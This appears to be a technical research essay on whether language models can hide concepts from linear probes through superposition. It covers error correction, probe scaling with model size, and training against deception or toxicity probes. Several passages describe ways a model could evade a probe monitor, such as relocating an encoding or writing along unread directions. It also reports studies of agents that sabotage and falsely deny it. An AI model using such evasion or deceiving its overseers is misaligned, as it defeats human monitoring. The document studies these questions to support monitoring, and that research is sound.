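Error correction suggests a further argument against hiding, although neither Hänni and colleagues nor Adler and Shavit make it. A correction layer can't distinguish a faint signal from interference, so it could erase a concept that a model wrote faintly to hide it from a probe. In the two-neuron example, it would reduce a hidden judgement of strength 0.2 to zero. To influence later layers, the model would have to write the judgement more strongly, and a probe along the same direction could then detect it more easily.

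The correction cutoff only has to exceed the interference, which is typically √(k/d) in a layer of width d with k other features active. A wider layer could therefore use a lower cutoff and let a fainter signal through. But the interference in a probe's reading falls in the same proportion, so the fainter signal would be just as easy to detect. Correction thus limits how faint a useful signal can be relative to the interference.

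A model could avoid this limit in several ways. It could write the concept strongly along a direction that the monitor doesn't read, so that correction would preserve the signal. A neuron in the next layer could respond to a faint signal before any correction takes place. Each layer in Hänni and colleagues' networks replaces the previous activation, whereas a transformer layer adds its output to the activation, so a faint signal in a transformer remains until some layer subtracts it.

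In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim looked for signs of error correction in GPT-2 small. He ran ten-token extracts of web text through the model, changed the last token's activation at an early layer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. When he rotated a real activation in a random direction, keeping its length, the probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and he called this flat region a plateau. He found no plateau around random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, where the probabilities began to change immediately.

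Hänni and colleagues call these plateaus weak evidence for error correction. Heimersheim cautioned that they might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces. He also found that the probabilities changed sooner when he moved an activation towards another real one than when he moved it in a random direction. He later became less confident in this result, because he and a colleague found that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference.

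The plateaus are even weaker evidence that a model erases faint *hidden* signals. In the additive model, an activation with k active features has length about √k. Turning it 40 degrees towards a fully random direction adds about 0.64·√(k/d) to a typical feature's reading, since sin 40° is 0.64. This is less than the interference that the model already has to tolerate. The comparison is only rough, because Heimersheim's random directions followed the covariance of real activations. A hidden concept would put its whole signal along one direction instead of spreading it over thousands of features, and his experiment did not test small signals of that kind.

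### Average and worst-case guarantees

A guarantee about computation can cover average errors, the chance of any error on a random input, or every possible input. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, compared the first two. They stored m features along random directions, switched on k of them at random, and asked how wide the layer must be to compute the AND of every pair. Each AND has its own neuron, which adds the readings along the two feature directions and responds if the sum exceeds a cutoff. Without interference, the sum is 2 with both features present, 1 with one, and 0 with neither, so 1.5 is an obvious cutoff.

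The table gives the width from each formula for k = 50 and m = 1,000,000. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m, so these widths are approximate.

| Requirement | Cutoff of 1.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs close to zero | 14,200 | 9,800 |
| Every output correct with high probability | 13,000 | 9,300 |

The first requirement is stricter because neurons share readings, so errors can occur together. If one absent feature happens to have an unusually high reading, its AND with each of the 50 active features may be wrong at once. Suppose one draw in a million produces a million wrong outputs and the rest produce none. The expected number of errors is then 1, although the chance of any error is only one in a million.

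The two geometries in the title come from the same effect. Each pair of one present feature and one absent feature gives a point whose coordinates are their two reading errors. The errors of the present features have one maximum and those of the absent features have another, so the points fill a rectangle. If every pair had its own independent errors, the points would fill a disc that contains the rectangle. The expected count depends on the disc, and the chance that every output is correct depends on the rectangle.

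With these numbers, the choice of cutoff matters more than the choice of requirement. Only 1,225 pairs have both features present, while about 50 million have exactly one, so false alarms have many more chances to occur than misses. The best cutoff for the second requirement is about 1.59. When m is much larger than k, the four widths in the table, reading across the rows, approach 16k log m, 4k log m, 8k log m and 2k log m.

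Both requirements assume random features and inputs. A layer could meet either one and still fail on a combination of active features chosen for its high interference. To handle every combination, a layer needs the larger widths from the bounds on linear reading. Similarly, a monitor with a low average error rate, or even a high chance of making no error on ordinary text, could still fail on inputs that an adversary selects.

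These results are consistent with the counting argument. For fixed k, the number of ANDs that a neuron could read from one activation grows exponentially with width. But Li and colleagues count only the width of the activation and give each AND its own neuron, so computing all the pairs here would take about 500 billion neurons. The model would have enough weights to compute only a small fraction of the functions that the activation could make available.

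### Whether training finds shared computation

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. One trained network that appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons probably wasn't doing so.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on 100 sparse inputs, each zero or between −1 and 1. The task was to add ReLU(x) to each input x. The simplest solution is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were computing the ReLUs jointly rather than one each.

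Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun and colleagues had placed the inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlapped slightly, so when the network carried the inputs through to its output, each one leaked into the others. Correcting for this leakage became part of the task. In effect, the 50 neurons were learning

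ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is the list of inputs and the matrix M mixes them together.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. Up to a point, a larger M produced a larger advantage, and the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions along which M had its strongest positive effect. The network had apparently improved its score by learning part of the mixing rather than by finding a way to compute 100 ReLUs.

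Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing term and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. In the resulting network, described earlier, each neuron does seem to serve several features.

A small example shows why the power matters. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so the two options are almost equal. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, which strongly favours missing both by 0.7. With squared errors, the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim learned only half the features. With each of the five higher powers they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it learned all 100 about equally well. The simple solution's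 fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

Given an assignment of neurons to features, three numbers describe most of this solution: an input weight for the neurons assigned to a feature, another for the rest, and a scale for the output weights. A network built from them has a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained one, and an assignment designed by hand did equally well. A drawback of the shared code is that the network's outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be. The smaller outputs reduce the interference that each active feature causes in the outputs of the inactive ones.

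Other evidence suggests that training can find such codes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that Gibson (2026) found similar codes in small networks trained to identify which inputs were active. Adler and Shavit report that, in later work with Alistarh, they found their own method, which uses a set of neurons for each AND, in small networks after ordinary training.

All of these are toy networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and its errors were again spread fairly evenly, but they did not check how it worked. They leave open whether deeper networks would learn such codes or anything like error-correction layers. Language models train on a different loss from either toy version, so it is unclear which solution is the better guide to them, ignoring half the features or sharing neurons. Training on the fourth-power loss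 can produce shared computation, but the squared-error result shows that having more functions than neurons is not enough to produce it.

### Untrained layers already make ANDs readable

Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer of ReLU neurons with random, normally distributed input weights and no bias terms makes ANDs readable. Finding a readable AND in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model computed it for a purpose.

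Their probe for the AND of two features sorts the neurons into two groups. In the first group, the neuron's weights for the two features have the same sign, and in the second they have opposite signs. The probe compares the average outputs of the groups. With weights of variance 1 and no other features active, the averages are:

| Features present | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
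|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are present, two weights of the same sign reinforce each other and two of opposite sign partly cancel. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Other active features add noise and change the scaling, but if their number stays fixed, the error falls roughly as 1/√d. The same untrained layer contains a readable AND for every pair of features.

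Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's observation that linear probes on language models can detect arbitrary XORs of concepts. The XOR of x and y is 1 if exactly one of them is present, so it equals x + y − 2(x AND y). A linear probe that can read x, y and their AND can therefore read their XOR.

The result makes a successful probe weaker evidence of what a model is doing. Suppose a probe detects the combination "this statement is false and the user believes it". The model might be using this combination to deceive the user, or it might represent the two facts for unrelated reasons while a layer makes their AND readable by accident. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies networks that must make every pairwise AND readable, and treats the trained readout as a stand-in for either a linear probe or later layers of a model. The same readout weights could exist only in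 the probe or also in the model, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which.

The result also makes one kind of hiding easier. A model could act on a new combination of features without new neurons to compute it if an earlier layer already makes the combination readable. Training would only have to give a later neuron the right incoming weights. A linear probe with those weights could read the combination too, but researchers would have to know which of the many available combinations to look for.

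### Tests in a trained language model

To test whether a language model computes something in its spare room, researchers would need a behaviour that depends on a combination of features. For example, a model might give a false answer only when it represents the statement as false *and* the user as unable to check it. Researchers could collect balanced examples of all four cases and fit probes for the combination at every layer. As a control, they could feed the same activations into a layer with random weights and fit probes to its output. Only accuracy clearly above the control's would suggest that training had made the combination easier to read.

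They would then have to show that the model uses the combination. Removing it while leaving both component features in place should stop the false answers, and removing an arbitrary combination that is equally readable should not. To show that the computation shares neurons, they could check whether the neurons that produce the combination are also needed for unrelated combinations. Swapping patterns of activity between features' neurons, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did in their network, would give much stronger evidence than listing neurons that respond to several things.

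To test separately for error correction, researchers could add the combination's direction to the activation at a tenth of its normal strength, then at two tenths and so on, and measure how much of it remained at each later layer. If the model corrects errors, small signals should shrink as they pass through the layers and larger ones should return to normal strength. If the signal stayed in proportion to the amount added, the model could use it even when it was faint. Heimersheim's plateaus cannot distinguish these outcomes because he changed many features at once.

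## What happens to readability as models grow

Researchers have fitted probes to language models with between a hundred million and several hundred billion parameters. If larger models use their extra width to represent a concept in more ways, probes should capture less of it as models grow. If later layers force a model to keep the concept readable, probes should do better on larger models and need fewer labelled examples.

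Under the slack argument, a refitted probe can get better or worse as a model gets wider. If the model encodes a concept along r directions in different contexts, a probe that covers them all has typical interference of √(rk/d), as calculated earlier for a layer of width d with k other features active. This interference rises with width only if r grows faster than d/k. If r grows more slowly, the concept becomes easier to read even though the model encodes it along more directions.

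The number of labels needed is more sensitive to extra encodings, because the labelled examples have to include every context. With 8 equally common contexts, on average it takes about 22 random examples to include each at least once. With 100, it takes about 520.

| Measurement as width grows | If slack dominates | If readability dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a refitted probe with plentiful labels | Rises only if directions multiply fast enough | Falls |
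| Labels needed to fit the probe | Rise | Fall |
| Accuracy in contexts missing from the labels | Falls | Stays the same or rises |

The last row matters most for hiding, but most of the published evidence concerns the other two.

### Probe error falls with model size

The most extensive measurements come from Wu and Wei, who built six datasets of up to a million labelled examples each. In every dataset, the examples come in pairs that share all their text except the part that decides the label. The probes have to detect:

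- whether a statement is false;
- whether an assistant is agreeing with a user's false claim;
- whether a piece of content violates a given policy clause;
- whether a request is harmful;
- whether a request inside a jailbreak, a text written to make the model comply, is harmful;
- whether an instruction hidden in a document or tool output is harmful.

Existing datasets were too easy to show a trend. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00.

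Wu and Wei fitted probes to 20 base models (models trained only to predict text) from five families, using between 32 and a million labels for each. One type of probe reads the last token at one layer, and the other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token.

On the truth dataset with a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. The seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to the curve

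E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86.

The rate of improvement varies by family and task. On the truth dataset, doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3, although OLMo-3 has only two sizes and Ministral-3 only three. Across the six tasks on Qwen2.5, the factor ranges from 0.75 for harmful requests to 0.89 for policy violations. But the fitted error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, for both types of probe.

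### Larger models need fewer labels

With few labels, every probe starts near the chance error of 0.5. As researchers add labels, the error falls towards the floor E(N). Wu and Wei describe the fall with

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels and B is a constant, about 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the truth dataset. The fraction on the right is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It equals one half when D = B/√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get halfway.

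When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to 240 at 72 billion. The fall was uneven, with the 3-billion model needing about 1,000 labels and the 7-billion model about 2,100. When they fitted the formula's exponent of N separately for each family, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64, so the square root is only a rough guide.

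They also tested whether the formulas predict results for models left out of the fit. Using the Qwen2.5 models up to 14 billion parameters, they predicted a floor of 0.065 for the 32-billion model. With 10,000 labels, the second formula then gives

0.065 + 0.435 × 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 5.72) ≈ 0.089.

The measured error was about 0.10. B here was fit to all seven models, so only the floor is a true prediction. Across all the families and tasks tested, the predicted floor for the next model was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases.

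The CC++ probe needed far fewer labels to get halfway on the largest Qwen2.5 model than on the smallest, even though it has 655,360 weights on the largest and only 21,504 on the smallest. Probes with more weights usually need more examples, so the difference between true and false statements must be much easier to find in the larger model's activations. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the slack argument, in which the number of encodings grows quickly with model size.

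But the halfway point is a poor measure of how many contexts a probe covers. In the earlier example with eight directions, a probe's error was half the share of contexts it missed. By that rule, a probe could get halfway to the floor on the largest model and still miss more than half of the contexts. The floor is more informative. By the same rule, an error of 0.18 would mean missing 36% of contexts, and an error of 0.056 would mean missing 11%.

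### Some evidence about unfamiliar contexts

The truth dataset also provides a modest test of transfer. It covers 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels, and no kind appears in both the labelled examples and the test set. The probe had to classify statements about marriages, for instance, without any labelled examples of that kind. It did this better on larger models. If each kind of fact had its own unrelated direction, the probe would have been close to chance on the test set at every model size.

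The contexts are still very similar, since every example is a short factual statement. Part of the score comes from a flaw in the test set. For statements about people's given names, a classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.85, because the correct name often resembles the person's full name.

Larger models also seem to make the judgement easier to access. With a million labels, the error of the last-token probe was 0.08 higher than that of the CC++ probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest, where a single token at a single layer was almost as informative as the whole stack. Wu and Wei also replaced the last-token probe's weighted sum with a small neural network of 256 hidden units. This changed the AUROC by an average of −0.001 over 13 models, so there was no sign that the layer held much more information about truth in a nonlinear form.

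Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes in situations much less like their training examples. They fitted four types of probe on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which ended with the assistant saying something it should have known to be false. Most of these conversations were artificial and fairly simple. The researchers then used the probes to monitor AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated work environments in which some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task.

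After each of the agent's actions, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probe should score a false denial as a lie.

The researchers tested probes on nine models: Kimi K3 and several sizes of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family, and almost every probe improved with model size. On the largest models, most probes had an AUROC above 0.90. The researchers fitted the probes on conversations and tested them on sabotage, so these results are better evidence about coverage than a test on similar examples would be.

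Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Two probes that read many tokens and layers together had an AUROC of 0.98 on it, while an ensemble of linear probes that each read one token at one layer had 0.89. On the other larger models, the four types of probe were within 0.05 of each other. Simple linear probes can therefore miss information in a large model that more flexible probes detect, but we can't tell from one model whether size or width was responsible.

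The inserted question also makes the test easier by turning an unfamiliar situation, sabotage by an agent, into the familiar one of answering a question about honesty. Gurnee and colleagues found that a language model used one representation of a character count to answer questions and another to decide where to break a line. A model might likewise represent its side task one way when asked about it and another way when choosing its next action. The probes in SHADE-Arena would then mostly test the representation used for answering.

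The smallest models may simply have been poor at understanding the question. Changing the question's wording altered a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion parameters or more.

### A weaker comparison of small and large models

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) compared 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They used contrast-consistent search, which fits a linear probe without labels. The method adds "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another, and looks for a direction that gives the two copies opposite scores with high confidence. They then tested whether the scores separated harmful claims about social groups from harmless ones and stayed consistent when a statement was replaced with its negation.

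The probe's accuracy was 0.75 or higher at 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but at only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that accuracy is higher and scores are more consistent in larger models.

This is weak evidence about the effect of size. The seven larger models are all versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, while the nine smaller ones include GPT-2 and several older models with quite different architectures. No model family appears in both groups. Some models were also further trained on instructions or on detecting hate speech, which improved the scores in both groups. The share of layers where a probe works is also a poor measure for monitoring, because a monitor needs only one good layer.

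### Width may buy cleaner reading

The improvement may occur because features overlap less in a wider layer. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) present the theory behind this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained toy networks similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features and far fewer dimensions. Some features appeared more often than others, as words do in ordinary text. By changing how strongly training shrank the weights, they could produce weak or strong superposition on the same data.

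With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features without overlap and ignores the others. Its loss comes from the features it ignores. If the i-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, adding up the probabilities beyond the first m features gives a loss proportional to

1/m^(a−1),

where m is the width. With a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

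With strong superposition, a network represents every feature, and its loss comes from the overlaps between them. In a network of width m, the squared overlap of two typical directions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 in language models, close to the value of 1 expected under strong superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites two later studies as further support for the inverse relationship between loss and width.

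A better arrangement of directions can't do the job of extra width. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that among ν unit directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0156, the same as the typical overlap of random directions. At a width of 8,192, it is 0.011.

This supports the idea that models use extra width to read their existing features more cleanly, which would help probes too. But it doesn't rule out extra copies of a concept. If the model with a million directions added another million for use in different contexts, the limit on overlap would rise by only about 0.1%. As long as the number of features active at once stayed the same, interference would barely change, and the loss would still fall in proportion to 1/m. So we can't infer how many directions a concept has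 from the relationship between width and loss.

The theory also connects this loss mainly to the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input and output. A model would represent a judgement such as "this statement is false" in its middle layers, where it is much less certain how many features there are and how much they overlap.

### Size, width and knowledge

Wu and Wei's results concern model size, which involves more than width. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 147 times as many parameters as the smallest, is nine times as wide, and has 80 layers instead of 24. Larger models also differ in the knowledge they encode and in how well they interpret a request.

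Two of the Qwen2.5 models have the same width of 5,120, although one has 14 billion parameters and the other 32 billion. The table shows how many labels the CC++ probe needed to reach an error of 0.10 on each.

| Task | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 460 | 350 |
| Agreement with a false claim | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| Harmful instruction in a document | 5,300 | 2,400 |
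| False statement | 17,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak | 96,000 | 29,000 |
| Policy violation | 150,000 | 110,000 |

The larger model needed fewer labels on all six tasks, so something other than width must have made these concepts easier to read. It has 64 layers, compared with 48 in the smaller model, and the CC++ probe reads all of them, which may account for part of the difference. The larger model's advantage is less clear for less accurate probes. To reach an error of 0.15 on the truth dataset, the 32-billion-parameter model needed 6,800 labels and the 14-billion-parameter model needed 3,700.

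Probe error also falls with model size at a fixed depth. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models on the six tasks, with the same number of layers within each pair, and the last-token probe had a lower error on the larger model in all 18 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the larger model is more than twice as wide but also has five times the parameters.

Statistical fits don't separate parameter count from width either. Wu and Wei's label formula fitted almost as well when they used width instead of parameter count, with a typical deviation of 0.024 rather than 0.023. When they predicted the error of a model left out of the fit, width did better than parameter count on the truth dataset and slightly worse over all six tasks.

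Training changes readability even when a model's width stays the same. The last-token probe's error on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 on the released version. A truth probe has more to detect in a model that has learned more about the world.

This explanation is especially plausible for the smallest model, whose last-token error was about 0.26 with a million labels. Interference alone could cause that error in a probe that pointed along the feature only if the noise were 1.1 times as large as the signal. By the √(k/d) estimate, that would take nearly 1,100 other features active at full strength in a layer 896 dimensions wide. It seems more likely that the model hadn't learned many of the facts. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects as well as famous ones, and a small model may not have learned, for example, whether the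 original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* is Hindi or Korean.

Greater knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the improvement with size. For the dataset on agreement with false claims, Wu and Wei kept only facts that a chat version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model had judged correctly. If larger models did better only because they knew more facts, the improvement should have been much smaller here. Instead it was greater than on the truth dataset, with each doubling of size multiplying the error by 0.75 rather than 0.86.

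However, this filter was a weak test of knowledge. To pass a pair, the small model had to say "yes" to the true version of a fact and "no" to the false one. It did so for only about one pair in eight. Random answers would have passed one in four, so the model may have passed some pairs by luck while knowing little about those facts.

Researchers also don't know how superposition changes with width. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues asked whether it would disappear in large enough models, stay at a constant fraction of features or increase. In their survey, Shi and colleagues still list as an open question whether the superposed share of features vanishes as width grows. The answer wouldn't settle whether computation can be hidden from probes, because a layer whose features were all perpendicular could still write one concept along two of its directions.

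The researchers in each study also had to fit new probes for each model, so the results show that researchers can find these concepts in larger models when they have suitable labels, but not that an old probe would keep working as a model changed. The researchers hadn't trained any of these models to avoid a probe, so training put no particular pressure on the models to use whatever spare room they had.

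### Varying width alone

To test the slack argument directly, researchers would need to train models that differ only in width and measure how well a fixed probe covers contexts it was not fitted on. They could use widths of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, with the same training text and number of layers. Each doubling of the width would also roughly quadruple the number of parameters, because a weight matrix grows with the square of the width. A second series could keep the number of parameters constant by using fewer layers in the wider models. An effect that appeared in both series would probably be due to width.

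The test statements should be ones that every model judges correctly in several different wordings, which would reduce both differences in knowledge and lucky guesses. Researchers could then collect balanced examples from 40 contexts, fit one probe on 20 of them and another on all 40, and test both on new examples from the 20 contexts that the first probe had not seen. A simple measure of coverage is

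(AUROC of the first probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the second probe − 0.5).

Coverage is 1 if the first probe works as well in the unfamiliar contexts as the second probe, which was fitted on them, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Dividing by the second probe's result corrects for models in which the concept is easier to read everywhere. If the slack argument is right, coverage should fall as width grows while the second probe remains accurate. If greater readability outweighs that effect, coverage should stay the same or rise.

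A fall in coverage would still need checking against behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny having this goal. Their probe detected 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to users of the free version. The model had learned to behave normally with free users, and the researchers suggest that it did not represent itself as having the goal in that context, so the low rate may not reflect a failure of coverage. A fall in coverage would be evidence of hiding only if the model kept acting on the concept in the contexts where the probe failed.

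Researchers could also widen a trained model by adding empty dimensions to its layers, choosing the new weights so that its outputs stayed the same. They would then continue training it on ordinary text. They could still use a probe fitted before the widening by giving it zero weights for the new dimensions. As a control, they would train an unwidened copy on the same text for the same number of steps. If the old probe lost more coverage in the widened model than in the copy, the extra room would be the most likely cause.

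## What training against a probe does to the encoding

Training puts more direct pressure on an encoding when developers include a probe's score in the training signal, for example by penalising a model whenever a deception probe fires. Probes are attractive for this because they are cheap and can score things that are hard to judge from text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) spent about $3,800 computing probe rewards for 300 training steps, and estimated that using a large language model with web search for the same grading would have cost about $344,000.

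Suppose that training minimises

L = T + λ(w·h + c),

where T is the loss for everything else the model should do, w·h + c is the probe's score on examples of the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score falls if the model stops the behaviour and no longer represents the concept. It also falls if the model writes the concept along a direction perpendicular to w, provided that later weights change to match. If the layer has little representational slack, the new direction will interfere with other features and raise T. With plenty of slack, T hardly changes, so the penalty may alter the encoding and leave the behaviour alone. This is especially likely if the behaviour itself lowers T, as it would if people gave flattering falsehoods high ratings.

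### Three outcomes

The penalty may change the behaviour. It may instead leave the behaviour in place but change the encoding so that the old probe can no longer read the concept and a different probe can, which we can call relocation. Or the behaviour may continue while no refitted probe finds the concept, which is a loss of readability. To distinguish these outcomes, we need a behavioural evaluation that doesn't use the probe, a test of the old probe and a test of a refitted one.

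| Outcome | Behavioural evaluation | Old probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | The behaviour becomes rarer | Fires less often | Detects the cases that remain |
| Relocation | The behaviour continues | Misses it | Detects it |
| Loss of readability | The behaviour continues | Misses it | Misses it |

The old probe fires less often in every row, so a falling probe score during training is little help by itself in telling which outcome occurred. Relocation and loss of readability both support the slack argument, but only loss of readability would defeat probing in general. Loss of readability is also the hardest outcome to establish, because a refitted probe can fail when it has too few labels or when researchers try the wrong layer or type of probe.

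The old probe can also fail without any new encoding. Suppose its scores average 2 for harmful responses and −2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and it raises an alarm for scores above 0. It catches 97.7% of the harmful responses. If training lowers every score by 4, it catches only 2.3%. But the ranking of responses doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.998, and moving the cutoff to −4 restores the probe's original performance. A shift like this needs no spare directions, so it is very weak evidence for slack. Researchers should therefore check the old probe's AUROC as well as its alarms.

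### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims. The model wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe located checkable claims in each answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct the suspect claims. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, scored how well it handled them, and this score was part of the reward.

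These reward probes did not read the activations of the model in training. The researchers ran its text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes there. To see why this matters, let y be the text, h_θ(y) the activation that the model in training produces for it, and h₀(y) the frozen copy's activation. The two possible scores are

w·h_θ(y) + c and w·h₀(y) + c.

Training changes the weights θ, which can change the first score even if the text stays the same. The second score depends only on the text, so moving a concept elsewhere inside the trained model does not raise it. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which rewards a model for generating useful training tasks as measured by a probe, uses a frozen copy for this reason.

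Prasad and colleagues' full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from monitoring the model's answers and correcting them as it wrote. Inserting retractions and corrections mid-answer made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points. The retractions and corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, with the system choosing the best of 32 attempts at each. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. It made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 instead of 63.6), so it had not improved merely by saying less.

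The behaviour changed, although the model itself changed only modestly. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this setting, but they caution that more optimisation might reverse this.

Even with a frozen copy, the model can still raise its reward without real improvement by learning to write text that the probe misjudges. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this by also rewarding legible answers that stayed on topic. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen copy and a probe to discourage performative reasoning, and one of its measures of success is the share of reasoning that the same probe flags. A fall in that share shows that the text has changed in a way the probe responds to, but an independent measure is needed to tell whether the reasoning has improved.

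The design also makes probes much less useful for detecting deception. Suppose two models write the same false sentence, one by mistake and the other while representing it as false. A frozen copy receives identical text from both, so the probe gives both the same score. The experiments also don't show how readily a model relocates a concept under pressure, because relocation would not have raised the reward.

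### Encodings that stay put

An encoding could still change as a side effect of such training. Prasad and colleagues checked for this by applying the reward probes to the trained model's activations. In the single training run they tested, the probes were as good at choosing successful corrections and retractions as they were with the frozen copy's activations, so the training had apparently preserved their ranking.

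In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) changed a model's behaviour much more, with no probe in the reward. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles that asked whether a goal followed from some facts and rules. Answering "derivable" without proof always earned a reward of b. Answering "underivable" earned r, but only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow, which it did with probability p. When the goal was not derivable, the false answer therefore earned a higher reward on average if b was greater than pr. Training with such rewards often reduced the share of these puzzles that the model answered honestly to 20% or less.

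On puzzles with two-step proofs, a linear probe fitted before the training could still detect the truth in models whose honesty had collapsed. The training had updated all of the model's weights, so even a large change in behaviour need not stop an old probe from working. The probe may have kept working partly because the model could still use the truth to earn a separate reward for valid proofs on derivable puzzles. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that probes can keep working after further training. These results weaken the idea that ordinary training will soon make a fixed probe fail, but they don't show what happens when training rewards evading the probe.

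### Training against toxicity probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two ways of training Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training, against a probe. They asked the model to reply to toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not. Each probe was a logistic regression on layer-20 activations, averaged over a reply, and was fitted on 500 examples.

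In the first experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and training made the model prefer the least toxic one. In a control, the text classifier picked the replies instead. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict the text of toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss as a penalty. The control had no penalty. Both experiments used either one probe or ten.

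Wehner and Fritz then measured how often the model's replies to 100 new comments were toxic. They also measured the AUROC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, those fitted before training but not used in it, and those fitted afterwards. Before training, 22 or 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
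| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Text prediction without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Text prediction, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Text prediction, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

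In the preference experiment, the model's behaviour changed but the old probes kept working. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to separate preferred from rejected replies encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. A simpler reason not to expect evasion is that the original model wrote all the replies before training began, so the probe never scored the activations of the model being trained. As with a frozen copy, moving the concept elsewhere in the activations would have brought no benefit in training.

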